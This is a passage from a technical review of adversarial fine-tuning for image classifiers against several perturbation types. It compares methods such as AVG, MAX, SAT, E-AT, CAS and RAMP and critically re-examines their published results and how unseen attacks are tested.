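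The two studies of natural perturbations show that the starting model can matter a lot even when the training is similar. In 2020, Gulshad and colleagues used CIFAR-10 networks pretrained on ImageNet, and training on a natural perturbation recovered all the accuracy lost to it. In 2021, Gulshad and Smeulders trained their CIFAR-10 networks from scratch, and recovery was the smallest among the six datasets. Gulshad and Smeulders attribute this to CIFAR-10's small images, which retain little usable information after a perturbation. But the images were just as small in the first study, so the different starting model seems a better explanation, perhaps along with the different training schedule.

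Perturbation strength makes a similar difference. Gulshad and colleagues note that an earlier study by Laugros, Caplier and Ospici found that training on natural perturbations did not improve robustness to attacks, and that adversarial training did not reduce accuracy under natural perturbations. They attribute the difference from their own results to how they calibrated perturbation strengths. That may be right, but it makes their findings specific to perturbations that lower accuracy by 10 points. The 11-type matrix, which uses an ℓ∞ attack thousands of times larger in mean squared change, shows nearly the opposite result.

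Similarity between two perturbation types doesn't reliably predict whether training on one will improve accuracy under the other. In the 11-type matrix, snow training raised accuracy under fog by 13.3 points, and fog training raised accuracy under snow by 13.5. Training on one ℓp attack raised accuracy under another by an average of 4.6 points. But blur and JPEG compression both discard fine detail, and training on either one lowered accuracy under the other by at least 20 points. Gulshad and colleagues found that elastic and wave distortion look alike, yet training on either one didn't improve accuracy under the other on CIFAR-10.

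Transfer can also differ by direction. ℓ∞ training raised ℓ2 accuracy by 7.7 points, whereas ℓ2 training lowered ℓ∞ accuracy by 10.5 points. The order of the runs may explain some of this difference, but testers still can't assume that a result in one direction holds in the other.

### From single types to mixtures

The effects of training on single perturbation types can't be added up to predict the effect of training on several together. In the study with APT, PGD and SSAH, training on each attack separately changed accuracy under APT by +2.5, −6.5 and −3.1 points, respectively. If these effects added up, joint training would have lowered accuracy by 7.1 points, to 50.6%; if they averaged out, it would have lowered it by 2.4 points, to 55.3%. Accuracy after joint training was 56.5%, which clearly rules out addition but differs from the average by about the size of the sampling error.

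For the CIFAR-10 network, adding up the effects of fine-tuning on one type at a time wrongly predicts that fine-tuning on a mixture will lower robust accuracy. Accuracy on nearly all the types was lower after the chain of three-epoch runs, but fine-tuning on 21 types, with one chosen at random at every step, raised weighted average robust accuracy from 33.5% to 51.4%. The experiments differed in several ways, including the number of epochs, but the most important difference is probably how long the model trained on each type at a time. Three uninterrupted epochs on another type allow damage to fog robustness to accumulate, whereas in a mixture a step that causes such damage is soon followed by one that repairs it.

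Adding new perturbation types to a training mixture can still lower accuracy on types already in it. When Wang and colleagues added semantic attacks to the training three at a time, average accuracy over all types rose steadily, but ℓp accuracy fell slightly. Adding edge, fog and texture attacks also slightly lowered accuracy under wood, elastic and pixel attacks, which were already in the training.

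Training on a mixture of perturbations can also help with types outside the mixture. The network that Gulshad and Smeulders trained on elastic distortion, occlusion, noise and saturation recovered 5.1 of the 10.2 points it had lost to wave distortion, and 6.9 of the 10.5 it had lost to blur. They report better overall recovery than with single perturbations. However, they applied all four perturbations to the same image instead of drawing one type per image, which may have made the training images considerably harder.

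A matrix also doesn't show union accuracy, because equal gains in two columns may come from the same images or from different ones. To measure it, the tester has to record which images each model gets right under each type.

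## Fine-tuning trials that give weak types more training

The simplest way to train on a mixture of perturbation types is to give each type an equal share of the training. Graded methods give weak types a larger share, and a hard split trains only on the weak types.

We know of no complete trial of a hard split, with every type measured before and after fine-tuning, though one may exist. The evidence so far comes from graded methods and from some fine-tuning runs that happened to train on the types a hard split would have picked.

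### Training on the weakest type alone

Croce and Hein took networks adversarially trained against one ℓp attack and fine-tuned them on another, for three epochs on CIFAR-10 or one on ImageNet. In seven of these runs, the starting network had its lowest accuracy on the new attack, so a rank cut-off of one would have selected the same attack. They also fine-tuned the same seven networks, for the same number of epochs, with their extreme norms adversarial training (E-AT), which mixes ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks.

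| Network | Original training | Weakest type, before and after training on it alone | Largest loss on another type | Union accuracy after E-AT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | ℓ∞ | ℓ1: 8.1% → 70.2% | ℓ∞: 65.6% → 33.9% | 51.2% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | ℓ2 | ℓ1: 34.6% → 68.9% | ℓ∞: 43.1% → 29.2% | 49.7% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | ℓ1 | ℓ∞: 22.0% → 44.2% | ℓ1: 60.3% → 25.4% | 40.1% |
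| ImageNet, XCiT-S | ℓ∞ | ℓ1: 2.7% → 33.9% | ℓ∞: 41.7% → 25.2% | 26.7% |
| ImageNet, DeiT-S | ℓ∞ | ℓ1: 3.1% → 30.1% | ℓ∞: 35.6% → 23.9% | 23.6% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ℓ∞ | ℓ1: 0.0% → 27.4% | ℓ∞: 29.8% → 18.0% | 21.7% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ℓ2 | ℓ1: 14.0% → 28.7% | ℓ∞: 25.0% → 18.0% | 23.1% |

Training on the weakest type raised accuracy on it in every run, often by a lot. But the type whose accuracy dropped most always ended up with the lowest accuracy of all the types, and union accuracy can't exceed that figure. Croce and Hein don't report union accuracy for these runs, but in six of the seven, E-AT's union accuracy is higher than the most these runs could have reached. For DeiT-S, the two figures are too close to tell which is higher.

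With a hard split, the type marked as weak can change from one round of fine-tuning to the next. For the first network in the table, a 60% threshold would have marked only ℓ1 as weak before fine-tuning and only ℓ∞ afterwards. A second round would then train on ℓ∞ alone. The ResNet-18 row suggests that this would lower ℓ1 accuracy, since training that ℓ1-robust network on ℓ∞ attacks reduced its ℓ1 accuracy by 34.9 points.

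Training on ℓ1 alone looks better when judged by average accuracy. For the same wide network, it raised the mean over the three attacks from 46.9% to 59.6%, compared with 63.6% after training on the E-AT mixture.

*Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* warns of the same side effect. Its theory links the gap in robustness between attacks to distances between logits, the raw scores a network gives each class.

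### Four ways to train on every type

The usual alternatives keep every type in training. Write $L_i$ for the loss on an image under the most damaging perturbation of type $i$, as found by an attack. With $n$ types, Tramèr and Boneh's average (AVG) and worst-case (MAX) strategies are

$$\text{AVG:}\;\; \min_\theta\, \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L_i\right] \qquad\qquad \text{MAX:}\;\; \min_\theta\, \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{1\le i\le n} L_i\right]$$

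Suppose an image has a loss of 0.4 under an ℓ2 attack, 0.9 under ℓ1 and 2.0 under ℓ∞. AVG trains on all three attacked versions, while MAX trains only on the one with the highest loss, the ℓ∞ version. MAX therefore already favours weak types, but separately for each image. When Croce and Hein tracked which attack MAX selected on CIFAR-10, they found that it was most often ℓ∞. The ℓ1 attack was selected three to four times less often, and the ℓ2 attack almost never.

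Stochastic adversarial training (SAT), from Madaan, Shin and Hwang, picks one type at random for each batch of images. If every type is equally likely, SAT minimizes the same expected loss as AVG, with noisier steps and far less computation.

Multi Steepest Descent (MSD), from Maini, Wong and Kolter, combines the types within a single attack. At each step it computes one gradient $g$, tries one move for each type, and keeps the move that raises the loss most:

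$$\delta_i = \Pi_{S_i}\left(\delta^{t} + \alpha_i\, v_i(g)\right), \qquad \delta^{t+1} = \underset{\delta_i}{\arg\max}\; L(\theta, x+\delta_i, y)$$

Here $v_i(g)$ is the direction that raises the loss fastest under that type of limit. For ℓ∞ it is the sign of the gradient, for ℓ2 it is the gradient scaled to length one, and for ℓ1 it uses only the gradient's largest components. A single perturbation may be built from ℓ∞ steps at first and ℓ1 steps later.

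Adding types increases computation more for some methods than for others. A ten-step attack needs ten gradients for each batch. AVG and MAX attack every batch with every type, so they need 30 gradients for three types and 210 for 21. MSD needs only ten for any number of types, because all the moves share a gradient, but it has to run each candidate move through the network to compare their losses. SAT needs ten gradients and no such comparisons. The formulas for AVG and MAX in *Defending Against Multiple and Unforeseen Adversarial Videos* (2020) allow any number of types and aren't limited to pixel noise. MSD is harder to extend because a fog attack, for example, adjusts the parameters of a fog pattern and has no obvious way to share a perturbation with an ℓ1 attack.

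Croce and Hein fine-tuned three ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 for three epochs with each of these methods. The table gives union accuracy over ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1, with standard deviations over five runs. Ordinary ℓ∞ training took 151 seconds per epoch on the same hardware.

| Method | From ℓ∞-trained | From ℓ2-trained | From ℓ1-trained | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 7.7% | 23.1% | 22.0% | |
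| AVG | 40.6 ± 0.4% | 36.8 ± 0.4% | 38.5 ± 0.5% | 479 |
| SAT | 41.0 ± 0.3% | 37.2 ± 0.4% | 38.2 ± 0.6% | 161 |
| MAX | 42.2 ± 0.6% | 40.0 ± 0.3% | 41.5 ± 0.4% | 466 |
| MSD | 42.6 ± 0.2% | 39.0 ± 0.5% | 41.5 ± 0.5% | 306 |
| E-AT with equal shares | 42.2 ± 0.3% | 38.9 ± 0.8% | 39.6 ± 0.5% | 163 |
| E-AT | 42.2 ± 0.8% | 39.4 ± 0.7% | 40.3 ± 0.3% | 160 |

AVG and SAT score about the same, as expected from their shared objective, but AVG takes three times as long. MAX beats AVG by 1.6 to 3.2 points in union accuracy, which is fairly good evidence that concentrating on the worst type for each image raises it. But average accuracy is practically the same for the two methods from the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 starts, and 1.7 points lower for MAX from the ℓ1 start.

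### Sampling by robust error

E-AT costs about as much as SAT and needs no comparison between attacks. Its procedure for each batch is short:

1. Choose ℓ∞ or ℓ1 at random, with the probability of each proportional to the model's recent error under that attack:

$$P(p) = \frac{\mathrm{rerr}_p}{\mathrm{rerr}_1 + \mathrm{rerr}_\infty}, \qquad p \in \{1, \infty\}$$

2. Attack the batch with the chosen type and update the model on the result.
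3. Record the share of the batch that the model got wrong, and add it to the running average $\mathrm{rerr}_p$ for that attack. The averages start afresh at every epoch.

The training attacks themselves supply the errors, so the method requires no separate testing.

The ℓ∞-trained ResNet-18 starts with test errors of 51.9% under ℓ∞ and 92.3% under ℓ1. E-AT uses training errors, which will differ somewhat, but with these test errors it would draw ℓ1 for 64% of the batches. By the end of fine-tuning, the errors are about 55.7% and 51.3%, which would lower ℓ1's share to 48%. The preference for the weak type is therefore short-lived. It is also mild, since even a type with 100% error gets only twice the share of a type with 50% error.

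E-AT also differs from SAT in leaving out ℓ2 attacks, which Croce and Hein did because the linear rule predicts that training on ℓ∞ and ℓ1 gives enough ℓ2 robustness. But all three starting networks were also most accurate against ℓ2 attacks (59.8%, 68.6% and 64.8%), so a hard split that keeps the two weakest of the three types would have selected ℓ∞ and ℓ1 too. The version of E-AT with equal shares can therefore serve as a test of a hard split, with SAT as its control.

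Leaving ℓ2 out of fine-tuning gives union accuracy 1.2, 1.7 or 1.4 points higher than SAT, depending on the starting network, and changes ℓ2 accuracy by at most 0.3 points. It leaves more training time for the two types that limit union accuracy, and training on those two also maintains ℓ2 accuracy.

This is the most direct support for a hard split, and it depends on that last condition. In the runs on a single weak type, nothing maintained ℓ∞ robustness, and it collapsed. MNIST is an intermediate case. Croce and Hein tested ℓ2 attacks there at a limit of 2, but the linear rule predicts protection only up to about 1.7. Training from scratch with E-AT gave 56.4% accuracy under ℓ2 attacks and 50.6% union accuracy, compared with 65.7% and 53.9% for SAT.

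Weighting by error improves union accuracy less than the choice of types does. Its gain over equal shares was 0.0 points for the model first trained against ℓ∞, 0.5 for the ℓ2 model and 0.7 for the ℓ1 model. Only the 0.7-point gain looks larger than the variation between runs. Croce and Hein suggest that weighting helps most when the starting model is weak on ℓ∞, the hardest of the three attacks, because the model then needs more ℓ∞ training than an equal share provides. When they trained from scratch, weighting raised a larger network's union accuracy from 45.1% to 46.4% but made no difference to ResNet-18.

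Training for longer can matter more. In a separate run that started from the ℓ∞-trained ResNet-18, union accuracy was 41.2% after three epochs of E-AT and 43.1% after five. Further training brought no consistent gain, and union accuracy was 43.2% after 15 epochs.

On ImageNet, E-AT reached 21.7% and 23.1% union accuracy from the two ResNet-50 networks, compared with 19.4% and 21.1% for SAT. Without a version that uses equal shares, it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the weighting and how much from dropping ℓ2. Favouring a weak type can also lengthen training. Croce and Hein gave ℓ1 attacks 15 steps and ℓ∞ attacks five because ℓ1 attacks are harder to optimise, so each batch moved from ℓ∞ to ℓ1 adds time. An epoch took about 20 hours with ℓ1 attacks, 6 with ℓ∞ and 13.5 with E-AT.

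### Sampling by loss in video classifiers

Kinfu and Vidal (2022), in *Analysis and Extensions of Adversarial Training for Video Classification*, developed a similar scheme for networks that recognise actions in short videos. They argue that equal sampling could leave a model more robust to some attacks than to others. Their adaptive adversarial training therefore samples each attack in proportion to the loss it causes:

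$$P(i) = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{N} L(\theta, x_k + \delta_k^{i}, y_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{B} \sum_{k=1}^{N} L(\theta, x_k + \delta_k^{j}, y_k)}$$

Here $\delta_k^i$ is the attack of type $i$ on video $k$, $N$ is the number of videos and $B$ is the number of attacks on the list. The method starts with random probabilities and draws one attack for each batch. Every few epochs it runs all $B$ attacks on the training videos and recalculates the probabilities. In the experiment with different attack strengths, Kinfu and Vidal updated the probabilities every ten epochs because more frequent updates would take a lot of computation.

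Sampling by loss can be much more uneven than sampling by error. Suppose a model has 60% error under one attack and 90% under another. Sampling by error gives them 40% and 60% of the training. If the model is also very confident in its wrong answers under the second attack, the average losses might be 1 and 6, and sampling by loss would give the second attack 86% of the training.

In Kinfu and Vidal's main test, the list consisted of seven strengths of a single ℓ∞ attack, from 0 to 12 in steps of 2 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale. The data set was UCF101, which has 13,320 videos of 101 actions. The test compared adaptive sampling with ordinary adversarial training at a strength of 8, and with a fixed schedule that raised the strength from 0 to 12 during training.

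| Training | Accuracy at strength 4 | At 8 | At 12 | At 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None against attacks | 2.7% | 2.4% | 2.1% | 1.9% |
| Fixed strength of 8 | 39.9% | 23.3% | 13.6% | 10.6% |
| Adaptive sampling | 38.3% | 25.7% | 18.7% | 16.0% |
| Rising from 0 to 12 | 42.2% | 29.2% | 21.0% | 17.2% |
| Falling from 12 to 0 | 24.4% | 11.5% | 6.6% | 5.4% |

Adaptive sampling did better than training at a fixed strength against strong attacks and slightly worse against the weakest one. But the rising schedule, which ignores the model's performance, beat adaptive sampling at every attack strength. The same strengths in falling order did worst of the four methods. The timing of strong attacks in training apparently mattered more here than adapting to the model's weaknesses.

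Another experiment used four kinds of attack. Two perturb the most influential frames, one changes a patch of each frame, and one changes the border. An undefended network had 0% accuracy under three of them and 7.0% under the patch attack. After adaptive training, accuracy under the four attacks ranged from 67.5% to 80.2%. These gains are large, but they were measured on only 100 test videos, which gives a standard error of about 4 points at these accuracies.

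Neither experiment includes a network trained on the same attacks sampled equally, so the results show that training on several attacks or strengths works, but not that the adaptive probabilities helped. Equal sampling would have been the natural control, since Kinfu and Vidal argue for adapting the probabilities because equal sampling falls short.

### How Calibrated Adversarial Sampling chooses a type

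Calibrated Adversarial Sampling (CAS), from Wang and colleagues, chooses perturbation types using a more elaborate signal than low accuracy. It treats this choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler repeatedly picks one of several slot machines and learns their payouts only by playing. Each perturbation type corresponds to a machine, each training step to a play, and the improvement in robustness to the payout.

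*Generalizing Robustness from ℓ_p to Unforeseen Attack via Calibrated Adversarial Sampling*, a workshop paper, divides the method into robustness testing, warm-up fine-tuning, and then fine-tuning with changing probabilities. The full paper concentrates on the probabilities, which come from four calculations.

**Progress on the type itself.** For type $v$ with importance weight $w_v$, the method fits a straight line to the logarithms of its recent losses, over a window of $W$ steps, and rewards a downward slope:

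$$R_v^{\text{self}} = -\,w_v \cdot \mathrm{slope}\left(\log L_v^{(t-W+1)}, \dots, \log L_v^{(t)}\right)$$

The logarithm makes the reward depend on proportional change. A fall from 2.0 to 1.8 counts the same as a fall from 1.0 to 0.9, so attacks that cause large losses have no built-in advantage.

**Effects on other types.** Whenever the method returns to a type $k$, it compares the new loss with the loss from the previous visit. It divides the credit or blame among the types it trained on in between, in proportion to how often it drew each one:

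$$R_v^{\text{others}} = \sum_{k \neq v} w_k\, s_{v,k}\, \log\left(L_k^{\text{old}} / L_k^{\text{new}}\right)$$

where $s_{v,k}$ is type $v$'s share of the draws between the two visits to $k$. The logarithm is positive if the loss on $k$ fell and negative if it rose.

**A bonus for neglected types.** The total reward $R_v = R_v^{\text{self}} + R_v^{\text{others}}$ goes into a score with a second term that is larger for types with few draws $N_v$ so far:

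$$\tilde{R}_v = \exp(\alpha R_v) + \sqrt{\frac{2\log\left(\sum_j N_j\right)}{N_v}}$$

This exploration bonus keeps the method from dropping a type because of one unlucky estimate. The constant $\alpha$, set to 10, controls how strongly the rewards influence the choice of type.

**The probability.** Each type's chance of selection is its score times its importance weight, divided by the total:

$$\pi_v = \frac{w_v \tilde{R}_v}{\sum_j w_j \tilde{R}_j}$$

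Finally, the method attacks a batch with the chosen type and trains on a mixture of attacked and clean images:

$$L_{\text{total}} = \beta\, L(\theta, x_{\text{adv}}, y) + (1-\beta)\, L(\theta, x, y), \qquad \beta = \tfrac{8}{9}$$

An invented example shows one complete choice among three types with equal weights. The last seven draws were fog, ℓ1, ℓ1, blur, ℓ1, fog, blur. Of the 100 draws so far, 40 were ℓ1, 35 were blur and 25 were fog. The recent slopes give progress rewards of 0.020 for ℓ1, 0.010 for blur and 0.005 for fog.

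Between the last two fog draws, the fog loss rose from 1.00 to 1.05, so the logarithm of the ratio of old loss to new loss is −0.049. Three of the four draws in between were ℓ1 and one was blur, so ℓ1's share is −0.037 and blur's is −0.012. Between the last two blur draws, the blur loss fell from 0.80 to 0.76, which gives a logarithm of 0.051. One ℓ1 draw and one fog draw came in between, so each type's share is 0.026. Between the last two ℓ1 draws, the ℓ1 loss fell from 1.50 to 1.47, which gives a logarithm of 0.020. The only draw in between was blur, so its share is the full 0.020.

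| Type | Progress | Effects on others | Total reward | $\exp(10R)$ | Bonus | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 0.020 | −0.011 | 0.009 | 1.09 | 0.48 | 1.57 | 30.0% |
| Blur | 0.010 | 0.008 | 0.018 | 1.20 | 0.51 | 1.71 | 32.6% |
| Fog | 0.005 | 0.026 | 0.031 | 1.36 | 0.61 | 1.97 | 37.4% |

ℓ1 made the most progress of its own but comes last, because fog got worse while the model was training mainly on ℓ1. Fog comes first even though its own loss is hardly falling. Accuracy plays no part in any of this. A type on which the model fails completely will get a low score if training on it achieves nothing.

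The importance weights can easily affect the choice of type more than the rewards do. If ℓ1 had the sixfold weight that Wang and colleagues give it on CIFAR-10, the final multiplication alone would raise its probability from 30% to 72%. When rewards are close to zero, types drawn about equally often get similar scores, and the method comes close to choosing at random with fixed weights.

The division of credit is also crude. The method doesn't measure each draw's effect separately, so it attributes part of a rise in fog loss to blur even if training on blur was helping. It compares losses on different batches of images, which adds noise. The previous loss on a type is recorded before the model trains on that batch, so the other types get credit for any improvement from that step. Averaging over thousands of draws may reduce the noise but won't remove this last bias.

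Wang and colleagues prove that fine-tuning with CAS converges to an optimal solution. The proof assumes that the expected loss is strongly convex (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point), which a deep network's loss isn't. They also point out that the proof doesn't depend on the sampling probabilities and applies to SAT and E-AT as well. So it gives no reason to prefer CAS over them.

### The trial with 21 types

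With 21 perturbation types, the main trial is the broadest test of targeted sampling. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-18 networks for ten epochs, using the calibrated attack strengths. The starting network for CIFAR-10 had been adversarially trained against ℓ∞ attacks, and those for CIFAR-100 and SVHN against ℓ2 attacks. They compared CAS with AVG, SAT, a version of E-AT extended to all 21 types, and "Order", which cycles through the types in a fixed sequence. They ran every method five times.

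In the robust averages for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the three ℓp attacks together get half the weight and the 18 semantic attacks get the other half. For SVHN, snow, fog and blur together get half the weight.

| | Original | SAT | Order | AVG | E-AT | CAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10: weighted robust average** | 33.51% | 51.41 ± 0.40% | 51.23 ± 0.15% | 51.46 ± 0.23% | 51.50 ± 0.33% | 51.79 ± 0.35% |
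| ℓp attacks | 31.13% | 53.81% | 53.95% | 53.47% | 52.86% | 52.91% |
| Semantic attacks | 35.88% | 49.00% | 48.51% | 49.46% | 50.14% | 50.67% |
| Clean accuracy | 82.90% | 84.62% | 82.92% | 84.56% | 83.56% | 85.26% |
| **CIFAR-100: weighted robust average** | 16.61% | 27.53 ± 0.46% | 27.12 ± 0.30% | 27.43 ± 0.32% | 27.62 ± 0.48% | 27.99 ± 0.37% |
| ℓp attacks | 19.03% | 28.69% | 28.75% | 28.56% | 28.60% | 29.23% |
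| Semantic attacks | 14.19% | 26.36% | 25.48% | 26.29% | 26.65% | 26.75% |
| Clean accuracy | 48.00% | 57.92% | 56.94% | 57.78% | 57.40% | 58.54% |
| **SVHN: weighted robust average** | 40.20% | 55.91 ± 0.73% | 53.03 ± 0.49% | 56.33 ± 0.41% | 56.32 ± 0.71% | 57.76 ± 0.67% |
| Snow, fog and blur | 41.67% | 63.62% | 60.63% | 63.51% | 62.86% | 63.81% |
| Other 18 types | 38.74% | 48.21% | 45.43% | 49.15% | 49.78% | 51.71% |
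| Clean accuracy | 80.40% | 93.32% | 92.82% | 93.02% | 92.06% | 93.86% |

CAS has the highest weighted average on all three data sets and adds almost no running time. It took 2,408 seconds on average, compared with 2,387 for SAT, 2,391 for E-AT and 2,375 for Order. AVG took about 20 times as long as SAT and did no better on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100.

However, random choice accounts for most of the improvement. On CIFAR-10, SAT raised the robust average by 17.9 points and CAS raised it by 18.3, so SAT achieved 98% of CAS's gain. It achieved 96% of the gain on CIFAR-100 and 89% on SVHN.

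Set against the differences between runs, the extra gain is uncertain on two of the three data sets. This table gives each method's lead over SAT in the weighted average, with rough 95% confidence intervals calculated from the reported standard deviations over five runs:

| Data set | E-AT minus SAT | CAS minus SAT | CAS minus E-AT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.09 ± 0.53 | 0.38 ± 0.55 | 0.29 ± 0.50 |
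| CIFAR-100 | 0.09 ± 0.69 | 0.46 ± 0.61 | 0.37 ± 0.62 |
| SVHN | 0.41 ± 1.05 | 1.85 ± 1.02 | 1.44 ± 1.01 |

Only CAS's leads on SVHN are clearly distinguishable from zero. CAS is also consistently ahead on the other two data sets, which is some evidence for a small benefit, but the choice of settings can matter as much. On CIFAR-10, the robust average ranged from 51.50% to 51.79% across $\alpha$ values of 1, 5, 10 and 20, a spread as large as the lead over E-AT. The chosen value of 10 gave the highest average.

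Sampling by error, which is in effect the graded rule for weak types, gave no detectable gain in the weighted average on any data set. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, it moved accuracy from the stronger group of attacks to the weaker one. On CIFAR-10, E-AT was 1.1 points better than SAT on semantic attacks, which were SAT's weaker group, and 1.0 points worse on ℓp attacks. Chance would not easily explain either difference. On SVHN, E-AT gained 1.6 points on the weaker group of 18 types and lost 0.8 on snow, fog and blur.

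CAS did better on SVHN because it avoided that exchange. It was 3.5 points ahead of SAT on the 18 weaker types and level with it on snow, fog and blur. An ablation, in which Wang and colleagues removed one component at a time, points to the reason:

| Version | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete CAS | 51.79% | 27.99% | 57.76% |
| Without the reward for effects on other types | 51.42% | 27.54% | 55.77% |
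| Without the exploration bonus | 51.65% | 27.76% | 57.59% |
| SAT, for comparison | 51.41% | 27.53% | 55.91% |

Without the reward for effects on other types, CAS performs no better than random choice, so rewarding each type for its own progress added essentially nothing. The gain came from favouring types that seemed to improve the others, and these are not necessarily the weak ones. Low accuracy may therefore be the wrong signal for choosing which types to retrain on.

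Order, which cycles through the types one batch at a time, reached 51.23% on CIFAR-10, nearly as good as the best method, whereas three uninterrupted epochs on each type had caused serious losses. On SVHN, Order fell about 3 points behind SAT. Wang and colleagues suspect that a fixed sequence lets the model overfit to the order of the attacks.

None of these figures is a union accuracy, and the main comparison gives no results for individual types. Targeting weak types should most improve the lowest per-type accuracies, but such a gain would barely change a weighted average over 21 types. If accuracy on one of the 18 semantic attacks rose by 10 points, the CIFAR-10 average would rise by less than 0.3 points. The trial may therefore understate the benefit of targeting for a user who cares about the worst case.

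### How reliable the semantic results are

Wang and colleagues say they measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack, which searches for pixel changes within an ℓ∞, ℓ2 or ℓ1 limit. It can't generate wood grain, snow or a kaleidoscope pattern, so some other procedure must have produced the accuracies for the 18 semantic attacks. The paper doesn't describe that procedure or give its number of steps and restarts.

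The test most likely runs the same semantic attacks used in training against the finished model. That would be reasonable if the attacks ran for enough steps, but with only a few steps it would overstate robustness, perhaps most for models trained against the same short attacks.

How much this matters depends on the data set. Semantic attacks make up half of the weighted average on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On SVHN, the ℓp attacks have a combined weight of 3 out of 36, so the unspecified tests make up about 92% of the average. SVHN is also the only data set where CAS has a clear lead. A weak test would probably inflate all the methods' results without changing their order, but confirming this would require stronger attacks on the same models.

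Wang and colleagues report a starting average of 31.13% over the three ℓp attacks for their CIFAR-10 network, which they say came from earlier published work that includes Croce and Hein's. But Croce and Hein's own ℓ∞-trained ResNet-18 averages 38.5% at the same limits. Croce and Hein used only two of AutoAttack's four attacks, but they note that these two give accurate results for adversarially trained models, so the stronger test is unlikely to explain a gap of 7 points. The clean accuracies also differ slightly, at 82.9% and 83.7%, so the networks may not be the same. If the higher average is right, the gain from fine-tuning with CAS on CIFAR-10 shrinks from 18.3 points to about 14.6. The comparisons between CAS, E-AT and SAT would not change, because all three started from the same network.

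## Tests on attacks left out of training

Fine-tuning a classifier on a list of perturbation types usually raises its accuracy on those types. Anyone who deploys the classifier also needs to know how accurate it is on types left out of the list. Published results on this are easy to misread because researchers use "unseen" and "unforeseen" to mean three different things.

### Three meanings of "unseen"

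| What is new in the test | Example | What good accuracy would show |
|---|---|---|
| The attack algorithm | Train with PGD at an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, test with Square Attack at the same limit | The robustness doesn't depend on one way of searching |
| The type, compared with the original training | Fine-tune an ℓ∞-trained network on fog attacks, test on fog attacks | Fine-tuning can teach the network a new type |
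| The type, compared with all the training | Fine-tune an ℓ∞-trained network on fog attacks, test on blur attacks | Robustness carries over to other types |

A new attack algorithm doesn't change which perturbations are allowed, so lower accuracy under it only means that the earlier attack was too weak. Testing carry-over requires a perturbation type that is absent from both the original training and the fine-tuning, which is what "unseen type" means below.

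Wang and colleagues call their attacks "unforeseen", meaning absent from the initial training. In their main trial, they fine-tune on all 21 types and test on the same 21. Twenty of the types were new to each starting network when fine-tuning began, but it had seen all 21 by the time of the test. The gains show that one network can learn many types at once, but not how well it would handle a type left out of fine-tuning.

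### Adding attacks in groups

Another experiment in the same paper comes closer to testing attacks left out of training. Wang and colleagues divided their 18 semantic attacks into six groups of three and added them, one group at a time, to the three ℓp attacks used in CAS fine-tuning. They tracked the average accuracy on each group throughout.

| Group | Attacks |
|---|---|
| 1 | Wood, elastic, pixel |
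| 2 | Snow, Gabor, JPEG |
| 3 | Glitch, kaleidoscope, blur |
| 4 | Edge, fog, texture |
| 5 | Prison bars, whirlpool, polka dots |
| 6 | Klotski (shifted blocks), HSV (colour), and presumably PPGD, an attack guided by a model of human perception |

If the groups were added in numerical order, accuracy on group 5 during the first four additions measures performance on unseen types. It fell slightly when edge, fog and texture attacks were added to the training, so training on more types can make a network worse on types left out. Accuracy on groups 3 and 5 then improved clearly when those groups were added, so any benefit carried over from earlier groups was well short of what direct training could give. Accuracy on snow, Gabor and JPEG attacks hardly changed when other groups were added.

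Wang and colleagues conclude that a broader variety of attacks improves general robustness, because the average over all attacks rose steadily. But each stage adds three of these attack types to the training, which could raise the average even if nothing carried over to unseen types. By the last stage, no unseen types remain. An average over only the types not yet used in training would measure carry-over better.

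The attacks are also grouped by their order in a list, not by similarity. Snow enters training with group 2 and fog only with group 4, but training on snow helped with fog in the 11-type matrix. Elastic distortion (group 1) and whirlpools (group 5) both warp the image. A gain on a group not yet used in training could therefore come from training on a similar attack in an earlier group.

### RAMP: aligning predictions across norms

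*RAMP* (Jiang and Singh, 2024) trains only on ℓp attacks but tests on several other kinds. One of the method's two parts, logit pairing, is meant to keep a network from losing its existing robustness while it learns to withstand attacks in a new norm.

Let $q$ be the norm that the network already withstands and $r$ the new one. For each batch, the method attacks every image under both norms and records the network's class probabilities, $p_q$ and $p_r$. It keeps the $n_c$ images that the network still classifies correctly under the $q$ attack, and adds a penalty when the two sets of probabilities differ on those images:

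$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\max} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{i=1}^{n_c}\sum_{j} p_q^{(i)}[j]\,\log\frac{p_q^{(i)}[j]}{p_r^{(i)}[j]}$$

The inner sum, taken over the classes, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. $\mathcal{L}_{\max}$ is the MAX loss over the two attacks. The weight $\lambda$ is 0.5 in fine-tuning.

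Suppose the network gives a cat picture 70% for "cat" and 30% for "dog" under an ℓ∞ attack, but 40% and 60% under an ℓ1 attack. The divergence is 0.18, and it would be zero if the two predictions were identical. Training therefore pulls the ℓ1 prediction towards the correct ℓ∞ one. If the network already mislabelled the ℓ∞ version, the penalty would not apply to this image, which couldn't count towards union accuracy anyway.

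Jiang and Singh choose the two norms whose allowed sets have the largest volume, and say that these are ℓ∞ and ℓ1 at the usual CIFAR-10 limits. But by the standard volume formulas, the ℓ2 set is larger than the ℓ1 set in 3,072 dimensions, so the rule would select ℓ∞ and ℓ2. Their choice still makes sense for the reason behind E-AT, which is that protection against ℓ∞ and ℓ1 tends to cover ℓ2 as well.

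The other part, gradient projection, combines clean and adversarial training. From the same starting parameters, the method runs one epoch of each and compares the two parameter updates, $g_n$ (clean) and $g_a$ (adversarial), layer by layer. It keeps the clean update for a layer only if it points in broadly the same direction as the adversarial one:

$$g_p = \max\left(0,\ \cos(g_n, g_a)\right) g_n, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,g_p + \tfrac{1}{2}\,g_a$$

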